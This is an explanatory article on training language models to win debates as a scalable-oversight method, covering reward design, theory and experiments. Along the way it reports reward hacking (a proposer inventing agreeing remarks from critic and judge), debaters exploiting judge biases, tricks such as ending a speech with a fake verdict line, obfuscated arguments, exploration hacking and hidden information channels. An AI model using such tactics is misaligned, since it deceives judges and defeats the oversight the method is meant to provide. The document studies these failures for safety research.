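# Adversarial debate training: teaching language models to win arguments against other models

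## What it means to train a model to win a debate

Adversarial debate training rewards a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, for convincing a judge. Another model, usually a copy of the first, argues against it. The judge can be a person, but in most training experiments it is another language model, often weaker than the debaters. Researchers hope that a judge who could not check an answer alone can still tell whether it holds up against strong counterarguments, and that models trained with such a judge will give more accurate answers.

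*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) includes a full debate from a training run at Google DeepMind. Given that y is three quarters of x and that x to the power y equals y to the power x, the model had to write x + y as a fraction in lowest terms, then add its numerator and denominator. The model first acted as proposer (Alice in the paper), the role that gives an answer and defends it. It took logarithms, found x = 256/81 and y = 64/27, added them to get 448/81, and answered 529, which is correct. The same model then acted as adversarial critic (Bob in the paper), the role that earns reward when the judge rejects the answer. The critic named no error and only urged the judge to look hard at a step where the proposer had differentiated a function. The proposer replied briefly that the derivative was standard and correct. The judge, a smaller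 model, read the question and all three turns and ruled for the proposer.

### From a verdict to a changed model

To turn verdicts into a training signal, the DeepMind team samples the judge eight times on each debate. The proposer's reward r is the share of votes it wins, and the critic receives 1 − r. If the proposer wins six of the eight votes, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The reward is constant-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. Both players reason before they write, but neither the opponent nor the judge sees that reasoning, so only the visible text can win votes.

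The rewards then change the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. In this setting researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Reinforcement learning adjusts those probabilities by having the model make several attempts, scoring them, and updating the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

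In the DeepMind set-up, the training program picks one turn of the debate at random, keeps the earlier turns fixed, and has the model write several versions of the chosen turn. The debate then continues separately from each version to a verdict. Suppose the chosen turn is the critique, and four versions of it earn the critic rewards of 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. DeepMind's algorithm is proprietary, but a common method compares each reward with the average, here 0.25. The update then makes the last critique more likely and the first less likely, and has little effect on the middle two. Other debates in the same batch train the model on solutions and rebuttals in the same way. The judge's weights stay fixed throughout, but the proposer and critic share one set of weights, which makes this self-play, and what the model learns as critic can help or disturb what it does as proposer.

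Before this stage, some projects use supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on example texts until it produces similar ones. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. This teaches the model what a debate speech looks like. Whether its speeches persuade anyone affects the training only in the self-play stage that follows.

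The update described above does not depend on whether 529 is the right answer. Kenton and colleagues had the reference answers (the ground truth) but used them in their debate runs only to measure progress. With an answer key, a developer could skip the judge and reward correct answers directly, which is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). Debate is meant for work that has no answer key, such as open-ended research or summarizing a very long document. The reward for such work has to come from a judge, and when the judge is a model, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

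A model acting as judge will make mistakes, and a model trained to win its vote can learn to exploit them. In one run, Kenton and colleagues left out the critic and had the judge score the proposer alone. In one problem, a boss adds nine letters, numbered in order, to the top of a pile over the course of a day, and a secretary types the top one whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 arrives after lunch and is typed first, and got 128. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 may already have been typed or may arrive at any point in the afternoon. The judge called the reasoning sound and voted for the proposer, whose solution included invented remarks from the critic and the judge agreeing with it.

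This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward by exploiting errors in how it is computed, without doing the task better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that every model they trained directly on a judge's reward learned to do this. The critic is meant to counter it, since the critic gains by pointing out the neglected letter.

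Debate training is part of scalable oversight, the search for methods that let a weaker supervisor judge the work of a stronger AI system. Arnesen and colleagues note that confirming the solution to a graduate-level physics problem takes expertise, and evaluating a literature review takes time. A supervisor who lacks the necessary expertise or time will reward work that merely looks good.

### The 2018 proposal

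Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. In their game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent said the most true and useful things. Each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. A judge who stopped there would pick Bob, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply gives the judge a fact that changes the verdict and that the judge would not have thought of alone. The debate ends when one side has no reply it expects to change the judge's mind.

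Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training procedure. They note that after training, the system can stop once it has stated its answer, because the debates have already shaped its weights. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's team at DeepMind likewise plans to keep only the proposer's first response at deployment. In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues also expected that human verdicts would be too expensive to collect for every debate, and suggested training a model to predict them. Most of the paper is theory, including a comparison between complexity classes and what a limited judge could learn from ideal debaters.

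"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network that never saw a whole image. The researchers trained it in advance to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels, and it reached 59.4% accuracy with six pixels and 48.2% with four. Two debaters then saw the full image, and one had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both named their digit at the start, then took turns revealing one pixel each. The judge picked whichever of the two digits better fitted the revealed pixels.

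The honest debater won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible false digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if it won any of them. When the liar did not have to name its digit in advance and could adapt its choice to the pixels already shown, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

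These numbers are weak evidence about language models, because the experiment trained no debaters of any kind. A search program with full access to the judge chose each pixel after simulating 10,000 continuations. The results therefore approximate the best possible play against that judge, but they don't show whether training could produce debaters that play that well. Unlike language models, which can write false sentences, these debaters also could not lie about a pixel.

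### Other things called debate

Much of the research on debate involves no training. Some researchers take models that haven't been trained to debate, have them argue when they are used, and check whether a judge decides better after reading the arguments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made debaters more persuasive without changing their weights, partly through best-of-N, which samples N arguments and keeps the one that scores highest with the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared stronger and weaker debaters, explicitly as a stand-in for training, and found that judges were slightly more accurate with stronger ones.

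Best-of-N experiments take far less compute than training runs, but they are an imperfect guide to what training would do. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that uses best-of-N this way in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), concedes that the method cannot show what a model carries over from one question to the next. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, might teach a model a trick that fools the judge on every question.

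"Multi-agent debate" usually refers to a discussion in which models work together toward the correct answer and none wins or loses. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), models that exchanged and revised their answers outperformed single-model baselines on six tasks. The prompt in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) instructs each model to treat the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and update its answer, and a majority vote then determines the final answer. That paper found that on CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the exchange always produced a worse result than a vote on the models' first answers.

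Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes friendly discussion between models from debate for oversight. The distinction matters because results from friendly discussion, good or bad, are not evidence about whether adversarial training works. Researchers can also train discussion teams, by giving all members a shared reward for a correct answer.

### Assigned sides, or a proposer and a critic

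Training experiments use two main formats. In assigned-side debate, the experimenters give each debater an answer to defend. Arnesen and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions about short stories. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge could read only the passages they quoted. One question asked why a family is travelling together. One copy of the model argued that they are missionaries out to colonise new planets, and quoted a character's plan to have many babies and build a community. Another copy argued that they are travelling to make money, and quoted a grandfather boasting of a hundred million dollars. Each then accused the other of misreading its quotation.

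The judge's preference determines the reward. In an earlier version that Radhakrishnan described in Anthropic's autumn 2023 update on debate, one side receives the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers, and the other receives the negative of that number. A single model therefore practises arguing for true and false answers equally often. Irving and colleagues' 2018 design avoided this by letting both agents choose their answers, even the same one, so that neither would have to lie.

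In the proposer-and-critic format, which produced the debate about 529, the proposer chooses the only answer being debated, so it can be right every time. But the critic's reward rises whenever the judge rejects that answer, which gives it an incentive to argue against correct answers too. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney and are content for it to lie, as long as the proposer's first answer improves.

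Both formats need a comparison that shows what the opponent adds. This is called consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge unopposed. In the assigned-side version, the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge can be easy to lead under these conditions. Before Arnesen and colleagues retrained their judge, a version of GPT-4, it agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, though the consultant was right only 50% of the time. In the proposer-and-critic format, the equivalent comparison is ordinary RLAIF, in which only the proposer addresses the judge, as in the problem of the nine letters.

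### Win rate, judge accuracy and proposer accuracy

Three numbers recur in this research and are easy to confuse. Win rate is how often a model convinces the judge. Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict agrees with the ground truth. Proposer accuracy is how often the proposer's own answer is correct.

If a proposer solves 75 of 100 problems but a critic persuades the judge to reject every answer, the proposer's accuracy is 75% and its win rate is zero. The judge's accuracy is 25%, since it is right only about the 25 failures. If the judge instead accepted every answer, the win rate would be 100% and judge accuracy would rise to 75%, although the judge would be no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Kenton and colleagues therefore track the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between verdicts and ground truth. It is 1 for a perfect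 judge and about 0 for one that guesses.

Real experiments also show that win rate and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Khan and colleagues found that judge accuracy rose as debaters got better at winning but fell as consultants did. When Arcadia Alignment selected increasingly convincing solutions to ten programming problems using only the judge's score, the proposer's win rate rose while its accuracy fell.

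When two copies of one model debate assigned sides in self-play, one wins and the other loses, so their average win rate stays at 50% however much the model improves. Arnesen and colleagues therefore ran a tournament between versions saved at different points in training, and had each pair debate every question twice with the sides swapped.

Which accuracy matters depends on what the debate is for. If people will read debates to settle questions, judge accuracy matters. It is also the only accuracy that can be measured in assigned-side experiments, because a debater who is told which answer to defend has no accuracy of its own. Proposer accuracy is the right measure when the aim is a model that still answers well after the critic and judge are removed.

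## Whether winning rewards the truth

Because the judge's verdict sets the reward, debate training makes a proposer more accurate only if correct answers win more votes than wrong ones. Whether they do depends on the critic and the judge as much as on the proposer.

### When it pays to be right

The proposer's reward is its vote share r, and the critic's is 1 − r. A player's best response is the strategy that gives it the highest reward against the other player's strategy. When each plays a best response to the other, neither can gain by changing only its own strategy, and the game is at a Nash equilibrium. Most of the theory describes play at equilibrium and assumes that training reaches it.

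Suppose that after the critic's strongest attack, the judge accepts a correct answer with probability a and a wrong answer with probability b. A proposer that is right with probability p has an expected reward of pa + (1 − p)b, which equals b + p(a − b). Being right therefore changes the expected reward by a − b, so the proposer gains from it only if a exceeds b.

| a | b | Gain from being right | Judge accuracy when half the answers are correct |
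|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 80% |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 54% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 45% |

The pair (0.9, 0.3) is roughly what advocates of debate hope for. With (0.10, 0.02), the critic wins nearly every debate and the judge is hardly more accurate than a coin flip, but a correct answer still earns five times as much reward as a wrong one, so the proposer still has a reason to be right. The signal is noisier, though, and telling a 10% acceptance rate from a 2% one takes about twenty times as many verdicts as telling 90% from 30% with the same confidence. With (0.4, 0.5), the judge is again close to a coin flip, but training pushes the proposer towards wrong answers, and more training makes this worse.

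These chances depend on which answer the proposer chooses to give, even for the same question. Training favours the wrong answers that survive best, so the relevant b is the one for the most defensible mistake the proposer can find. In the problem of the nine letters, 128 came from a tidy argument that neglected one possibility, so it presumably stood a better chance with the judge than a number picked at random.

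The critic earns 1 − b on average against wrong answers and 1 − a against correct ones. It has the same incentive to attack both, although exposing wrong answers widens the gap between a and b and discrediting correct ones narrows it. If the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything, a and b both fall to zero and the proposer has nothing to learn from. Some early runs by Kenton and colleagues came close to this. They also prompted the critic to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, but still rewarded it with 1 − r. A cooperative critic, which is rewarded when its partner answers correctly, has no motive to attack a correct answer.

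The case for an adversarial critic depends on true objections working better on the judge than false ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports relevant measurements from three pairings of a judge model with a task. When a critic joined a proposer that had been arguing alone, false acceptances fell by 7.3, 10.0 and 9.2 percentage points, while false rejections changed by less than 3 points. The gap between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers therefore widened in all three pairings.

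### Why a lie might be harder to defend

The 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues rests on the claim that, in a debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They called this an empirical matter that could vary from one setting to another. The claim assumes that defending a false answer forces the debater to make further false or weak statements, that the opponent can find one of them, and that the judge will recognise the flaw once the opponent points to it.

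Experiments with people showed that dishonest debaters can avoid refutation more easily than the claim suggests. *Debate update*, a 2020 post by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates in which people argued over physics questions before human judges. Dishonest debaters gave evasive answers, or made only true statements that together implied something false. They also made ambiguous statements early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The researchers changed the rules to block each of these tactics. They introduced cross-examination to counter ambiguity. The organisers save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since, so it can't adapt its answer to later arguments.

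A reward for winning can also teach overconfidence. Suppose a statement has a 98% chance of being true, and an honest debater says 98% while a dishonest one says 99.99%. In 98 cases out of 100, the statement turns out true and the dishonest debater looks like the better forecaster. Barnes and Christiano replaced the reward for winning with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives a debater the best expected score for stating what it believes.

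Finding the flaw is a separate skill. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, in most failed decisions by critics and judges, the model either accepted the proposer's way of breaking up the problem or treated the proposer's claims and the examples provided as verification. For example, a critic that accepts a solution's assumption that letter 9 is typed first can go through the rest line by line and find nothing wrong.

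A critic that has found the flaw still has to convince the judge. In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues used ground truth to train a model to write critiques that would convince the judge. The model learned slowly, and they suspect that the judge was too noisy and too hard to sway. In some disputes, the judge also has no way to tell who is right. Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters who can argue indefinitely about whether a coin landed heads because nobody reveals it.

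### What unlimited debaters could settle

The formal support for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If one model gives it a solution to check, it can also settle those in NP, where solutions may be hard to find but are quick to check. If a second model acts as a critic, the first model's statement must withstand every possible reply.

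Each extra turn adds another layer of this kind. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate lets the judge settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP. It includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on turns. The proof is short because a textbook theorem shows that every PSPACE problem can be written as a chain of the form "there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a move such that...", with a quick check at the end, and the debaters' turns follow that chain.

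Their example is counting the primes up to some large number. In a small version, the range ends at 16 and contains six primes. Suppose the proposer claims there are seven and must split that total between the two halves of the range. It says there are four between 1 and 8, which is true, and three between 9 and 16, which is false. The critic points to the upper half. The proposer splits again, claiming one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and the critic again points to the upper part. Two more splits commit the proposer to saying that 15 is prime. The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and check whether 15 is prime. For a range up to 2¹⁰⁰, a hundred splits are enough.

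With the right judge and optimal play, a is 1 and b is 0. Barnes and Christiano later used cross-examination to extend the method to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions take exponential time to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the judge needs only about log n queries for any problem a debate can decide, where n is the length of the input, so doubling that length adds only a fixed number of queries.

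The result depends on severe assumptions, though, because both debaters must have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and the judge must never make a mistake on the small question at the end. In the prime-counting game, the critic has to know the true count in each half, and for a range up to 2¹⁰⁰, finding it takes far more computation than anything the judge does. Irving and colleagues presented the result as an analogy and did not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

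### Obfuscated arguments

A dishonest debater can exploit the limits of real debaters. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, although neither can say where. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but no known practical method can find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, arguing in two steps that there is none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one step is false. To pick a false step reliably, it would have to know where a factor lies, and doing this repeatedly over smaller and smaller ranges would amount to factoring the number. So the honest debater can only guess, and the range it ends up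 with will almost always contain no factor.

In the prime-counting game, the critic won because it always knew which half contained the lie. A critic without that knowledge has to pick a step at random. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, the critic exposes it once in a thousand debates. The flawed argument therefore survives with probability b = 0.999, while an honest argument of the same length survives with probability a = 1. The debater has almost no incentive to be right, even though the judge has made no errors.

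Barnes and Christiano thought an honest debater could answer the RSA example by explaining to the judge why failing to find a factor proves little. They worried more about the physics debates, where they could build such arguments for every question they studied. The general method is to pick a subclaim that would support the debater's answer, sounds like something an honest debater would say, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is false. The debater argues for the subclaim, then repeats the process one level down. After enough rounds, it is either defending something true or has collected a stock of false claims that it is allowed to assume.

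Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. When the researchers wrote out honest arguments for the physics questions, two of the arguments had already reached around 30 steps each when less than half finished. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side on a single step. The researchers concluded that debate can support an argument that is either short enough for a random search to find a flaw or robust enough that only many flaws together could overturn it. Much of the theoretical work since then has been an attempt to define a robust argument precisely.

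### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a protocol that prevents a dishonest debater from hiding an error in its argument. In the simplest version, the proposer writes out every step of its reasoning, in steps small enough for a person to judge. The critic names one step it considers wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. An honest critic beats even a liar with unlimited computing power, because it can find an error by going through the steps in order, which takes about as much computation as writing the argument.

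The protocol also has a version for judgements on which people disagree. The example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, where the plan excludes any study with a clear methodological flaw. When the proposer excludes a study, it has to state how likely a person would be to see such a flaw, say 75%. If the critic objects, the question goes to human raters, and the proposer wins if close to 75% of them see the flaw. The number of ratings doesn't depend on the length of the review, but it grows with K, a measure of how far the final conclusion can move when human judgements change slightly. The printed constants are meant for the proof and are impractical to use, since they require about 20 million ratings even when K is 1.

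Under these rules, the judge sides with the proposer at least three fifths of the time when the claim is true and at most two fifths of the time when it is false. These requirements are called completeness and soundness, and they correspond to a and b. They are stricter than the condition for training because a must be above one half and b below it, which lets anyone repeat the debate and trust the majority verdict. If a were 0.10 and b were 0.02, debate would still reward a proposer for being right, but it would fail as a way to settle questions.

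*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of an argument a person could judge may be far too long to write, even when the model's own computation is short. Its protocol also assumes that debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argued for competing models partly because the classic results about a single prover fail once a computation has to consult something like human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since extended single-prover methods to computations of that kind, so in theory an opponent is not always necessary.

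### Asking the critic for probabilities

Recursive debate avoids the long transcript, because the players follow only one branch of the argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the recursion and changed the critic's job. The critic becomes an estimator, which no longer has to locate the flaw. It only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, and it falls to the proposer (the prover, in the paper) to show that these estimates are off. A debate runs as follows:

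1. The proposer answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The proposer says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, and the proposer named the right direction, the proposer gains and the estimator loses the same amount.
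4. The proposer picks the subclaim whose probability looks most wrong to it, and the debate continues there.
5. In the last round, human judgement checks the estimator's probability directly.

In the RSA example, the number's smaller factor must lie below its square root. A dishonest proposer could divide the numbers up to the square root into ten ranges and claim that none contains a factor. The estimator can work out that exactly one of the ten claims is false, but not which one. It therefore gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and gives no chance to all ten being true together, which is consistent with its view that the number is not prime. The proposer now has to find a probability that is wrong. If it picks a range and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 the nine times in ten that the range is empty and loses 0.9 the one time in ten that it isn't, so on average it gains nothing.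 The critic lost under the old rules because it couldn't locate the flaw, but this no longer puts it at a disadvantage.

Under the new rules, however, an estimator can also use small doubts to defeat a correct argument. Suppose a proof has 100 steps that all have to hold. If the estimator gives each step a 1% chance of being wrong and assumes that no two steps are wrong at once, its estimates imply that the conclusion is certain to fail. The honest proposer can then object only to estimates that are each off by 1%. To rule this out, the theorem requires the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρ times ε. For the 100-step proof, ρ is 100.

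A majority is far more stable. Suppose two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. Each favourable study would therefore need a 25% chance of being wrong before the conclusion was sure to flip, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. A proposer that can find only unstable arguments loses on average even when it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, and suggest machine-checked proofs for mathematics, where arguments often depend on every step.

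For a debate with d rounds of subclaims, the theorem guarantees an honest proposer an expected reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ if it has a stable argument and can answer all the subclaims. Against any proposer strategy, some estimator can limit the average reward to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions the proposer answers correctly. This limit serves the same purpose as requiring a > b, since reward can rise only with accuracy. Three of the present authors found and fixed an error in an earlier preprint's definition of stability.

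The estimator's side of the guarantee has two weaknesses. The computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round. With ten subclaims, one factor in the bound is already about a billion. The proof also builds the estimator by a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so the paper says the procedure "cannot be run". A good estimator exists, but ordinary training would have to find it another way.

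### Honesty question by question

The 2025 guarantee holds on average over many questions, and it lets the winning estimator depend on what the proposer does. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions with simpler rules. The proposer breaks its claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the critic then shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities it can compute from the structure of the argument, and the debate moves to that subclaim.

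Suppose the proposer says that two thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, when no majority does. The proposer must then have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. A critic who picks one of the supposedly favourable papers at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a false description. If the proposer instead counts 50 favourable papers out of 99, the critic can win by pointing out that one bad paper would reverse the result.

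In this protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy on every question, meaning that it is each side's best choice whatever the other does. The incentive to be honest in any one debate can still be tiny. With ρ at 4 and five levels of subclaims, the critic catches a lie about once in 1,024 (4⁵) debates, so a is 1 and b is about 0.999. Running about 5,000 debates on the question would expose the lie more than 99% of the time. By comparison, checking the whole tree with 99 subclaims per level would mean looking at about 9.5 billion subclaims. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better, and all the theory so far treats it that way.

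All these guarantees concern whether the verdict is right. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many different honest arguments can lead to the same correct verdict, and that a debater can choose among them for reasons unrelated to the verdict. They studied the 2023 protocol, in which the judge tolerates small errors in the proposer's stated probabilities. A proposer can adjust its probabilities within that tolerance to convey information unrelated to the question, and still win. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

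### What training has to achieve

A theorem about best responses helps only if training produces models that play close to those responses. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The paper's example is a somewhat superhuman research agent that works inside an AI company and might sabotage the research by reporting false results.

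The argument has four parts: training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the game; at any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases; continued training during use keeps that share from growing; and in the setting where the system is used, a small number of errors could not do serious damage.

The claim about equilibrium is the hardest to support. A flat learning curve shows that the players have stopped improving, but they could be stuck rather than at equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them. A critic might never use a good counterargument, to keep it hidden from people. Nobody yet knows how to rule this out. As one check, Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing the proposer and continuing to train the critic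 against it. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, they would count that as evidence against exploration hacking.

This matters for a and b because both are based on the strongest attack. If the critic lags behind, b stays too high, and the proposer learns to make mistakes that a better critic would have caught. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the critic several times for every update to the proposer, so that the proposer always learns from a critic near its best. This is awkward in self-play with shared weights because each update changes both players.

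Buhl and colleagues also need the judge to be right often enough and to err without consistent bias. They expect random errors to cancel out over training, but debaters can exploit a consistent bias. Some true answers may have no step-by-step defence, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which project is worth pursuing. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate for its claim about errors at equilibrium, and whether real arguments are stable enough remains an open question. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make a strong case along these lines today.

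### An attempt to train the protocol

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models using prover-estimator debate on QuALITY, a multiple-choice test on long reading passages. In the main runs, the proposer and estimator were separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B, which has about one billion parameters. Larger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, took the place of the human judge at the end of each debate, with a majority vote over several checks.

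Little changed during training. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the proposer's average reward was mostly negative. Results were similar for models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the proposer's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and nearly all of the estimator's probabilities were close to 50%.

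Guan and Hou conclude that the agents settled into degenerate strategies, and that this failure reflects a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way gradient-based training works. They add that the results do not refute the protocol. Their own measurements make the structural explanation hard to accept. The proposer's KL divergence, which measures how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the original model, stayed almost flat, and they note that a frozen proposer would probably have behaved the same way. Since training hardly changed the proposer, it did not converge on any strategy.

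The schedule may explain much of this. The main runs lasted at most 100 iterations and updated the proposer every fifth one, so it received no more than 20 updates. Its reward was noisy and only weakly related to correctness, because it depended on the language-model judge's verdicts on badly formed subclaims. The model was also small for breaking a claim about a long story into sensible parts. The runs at 3 and 8 billion parameters are some evidence that size alone was not the problem, but those models are still small, and Guan and Hou list scale and computing power among their study's limitations.

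The estimator's training also differed from the protocol in the theorem, where the estimator loses exactly what the proposer gains. It instead learned by supervised training to match the judge model's labels, with a penalty equal to the squared error of its probabilities. This is a reasonable way to get calibrated estimates, but it does not test whether the protocol's own reward would produce them. The debates were shallow, and none was designed to contain an obfuscated argument, so the experiment could not show whether the protocol solves the problem it was built for.

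The study does support a narrower conclusion. Proof that a good estimator exists is little evidence that a given training run will find one, and the results suggest that small models with noisy rewards do not. Guan and Hou propose first establishing a reliable judge and coherent subclaims, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and only then letting the proposer learn against it.

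## Training debaters who are assigned a side

Training on assigned sides can only make a model argue better for whichever answer it gets, so the method is useful only if a judge finds the truth more often once both sides have improved. Anthropic ran the first training of this kind in 2023, with unclear results. A year later, Arnesen and colleagues at New York University (NYU) found a small positive effect.

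### Anthropic's first attempt

Both groups used the QuALITY test and hid the story from the judge. Michael (2024) says in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the stories are 5,000 to 8,000 words long. Bowman (2023) adds in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that the test's makers made sure nobody could answer the questions by skimming or searching for keywords.

The debaters and the judge in Radhakrishnan's experiment at Anthropic were all versions of Claude 2. Each question came with two answers, the correct one and a tempting wrong one. Each debater wrote a single speech without seeing the other's, because in earlier attempts at the company, models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. A program checked every quotation against the story and labelled it verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only the verified ones.

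In one debate, the question was where a character called Dan takes his companion Blote in a flying machine. The debater for the wrong answer, a time machine factory, had three verified quotations, including one in which Blote says he must be looking at the assembly area. The debater for the correct answer, a prison, quoted the decisive passage, where Dan says that this is where people "do time" and the machine passes through a barred door. But the program failed to match that quotation to the story, so the judge saw the best evidence in the debate labelled as unverified. A check like this stops debaters from inventing text, but they can still quote selectively.

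Each debater's reward was the judge's score (logit) for its own answer minus the score for the other answer. If the judge put 80% on one answer and 20% on the other, the debater defending the first answer received ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, for its speech, and its opponent received −1.39.

At first the judge stayed fixed, and the debaters learned a formula that it rewarded. When arguing for a wrong answer, they conceded that the other answer might look right at first glance, then claimed that a closer look favoured their own. The researchers then trained the judge alongside the debaters, using the correct answers to the training questions, and the trick stopped being a problem.

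On 500 held-out questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% before its training to 74.7% after 25 steps and 77.7% after 50. A judge that read no speeches stayed at about 67% even after the same training, so the speeches helped. Bowman reports that the debaters also became more persuasive, gaining 100 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 64% of debates against the earlier version.

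Bowman concluded from these results that the whole system had become better at finding the truth even as the dishonest debater grew more effective. That describes the system fairly, but it doesn't show that better debaters helped. The accuracy figures compare versions of the judge, averaged over debaters of every strength, and the judge had been learning from correct answers, which could explain the whole rise in accuracy.

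Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between accuracy and the strength of the debaters, and thought the models' limited abilities were the likely reason. The format may also have contributed, since a debater that never sees the opposing speech cannot point out specific errors in it. Accuracy did depend heavily on the difference in strength between the two debaters, although the trained judge handled unequal debaters better.

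### A judge that stays fixed

Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge first and then froze it, so any later change in its accuracy had to come from the debaters. Each debate had two turns. The debaters wrote at the same time in each turn, and they could read each other's first speech before writing their second.

The judge was GPT-4-Turbo. *NYU Debate Training Update*, an interim report that Arnesen posted online as samarnesen (2024), explains why it needed training. The original model's probabilities clustered near 0 and 1 and were a poor guide to whether it was right. The untrained model was also easy to trick. Its error rate rose by 10 percentage points when a speech for the wrong answer ended with a line naming the speaker as the winner, written in the judge's verdict format. Opening and closing the speech with a bare restatement of the question and the wrong answer had the same effect.

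The team fine-tuned this judge on transcripts that people had already judged, with 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts in the final version. It learned to predict the person's verdict and confidence, even though roughly one verdict in ten was wrong, whereas Anthropic's judge had learned from correct answers. The human confidence levels taught the model when to give lower confidence. According to samarnesen, training on correct answers gave less calibrated results. A calibrated judge is right about 70% of the time when it gives a verdict with 70% confidence.

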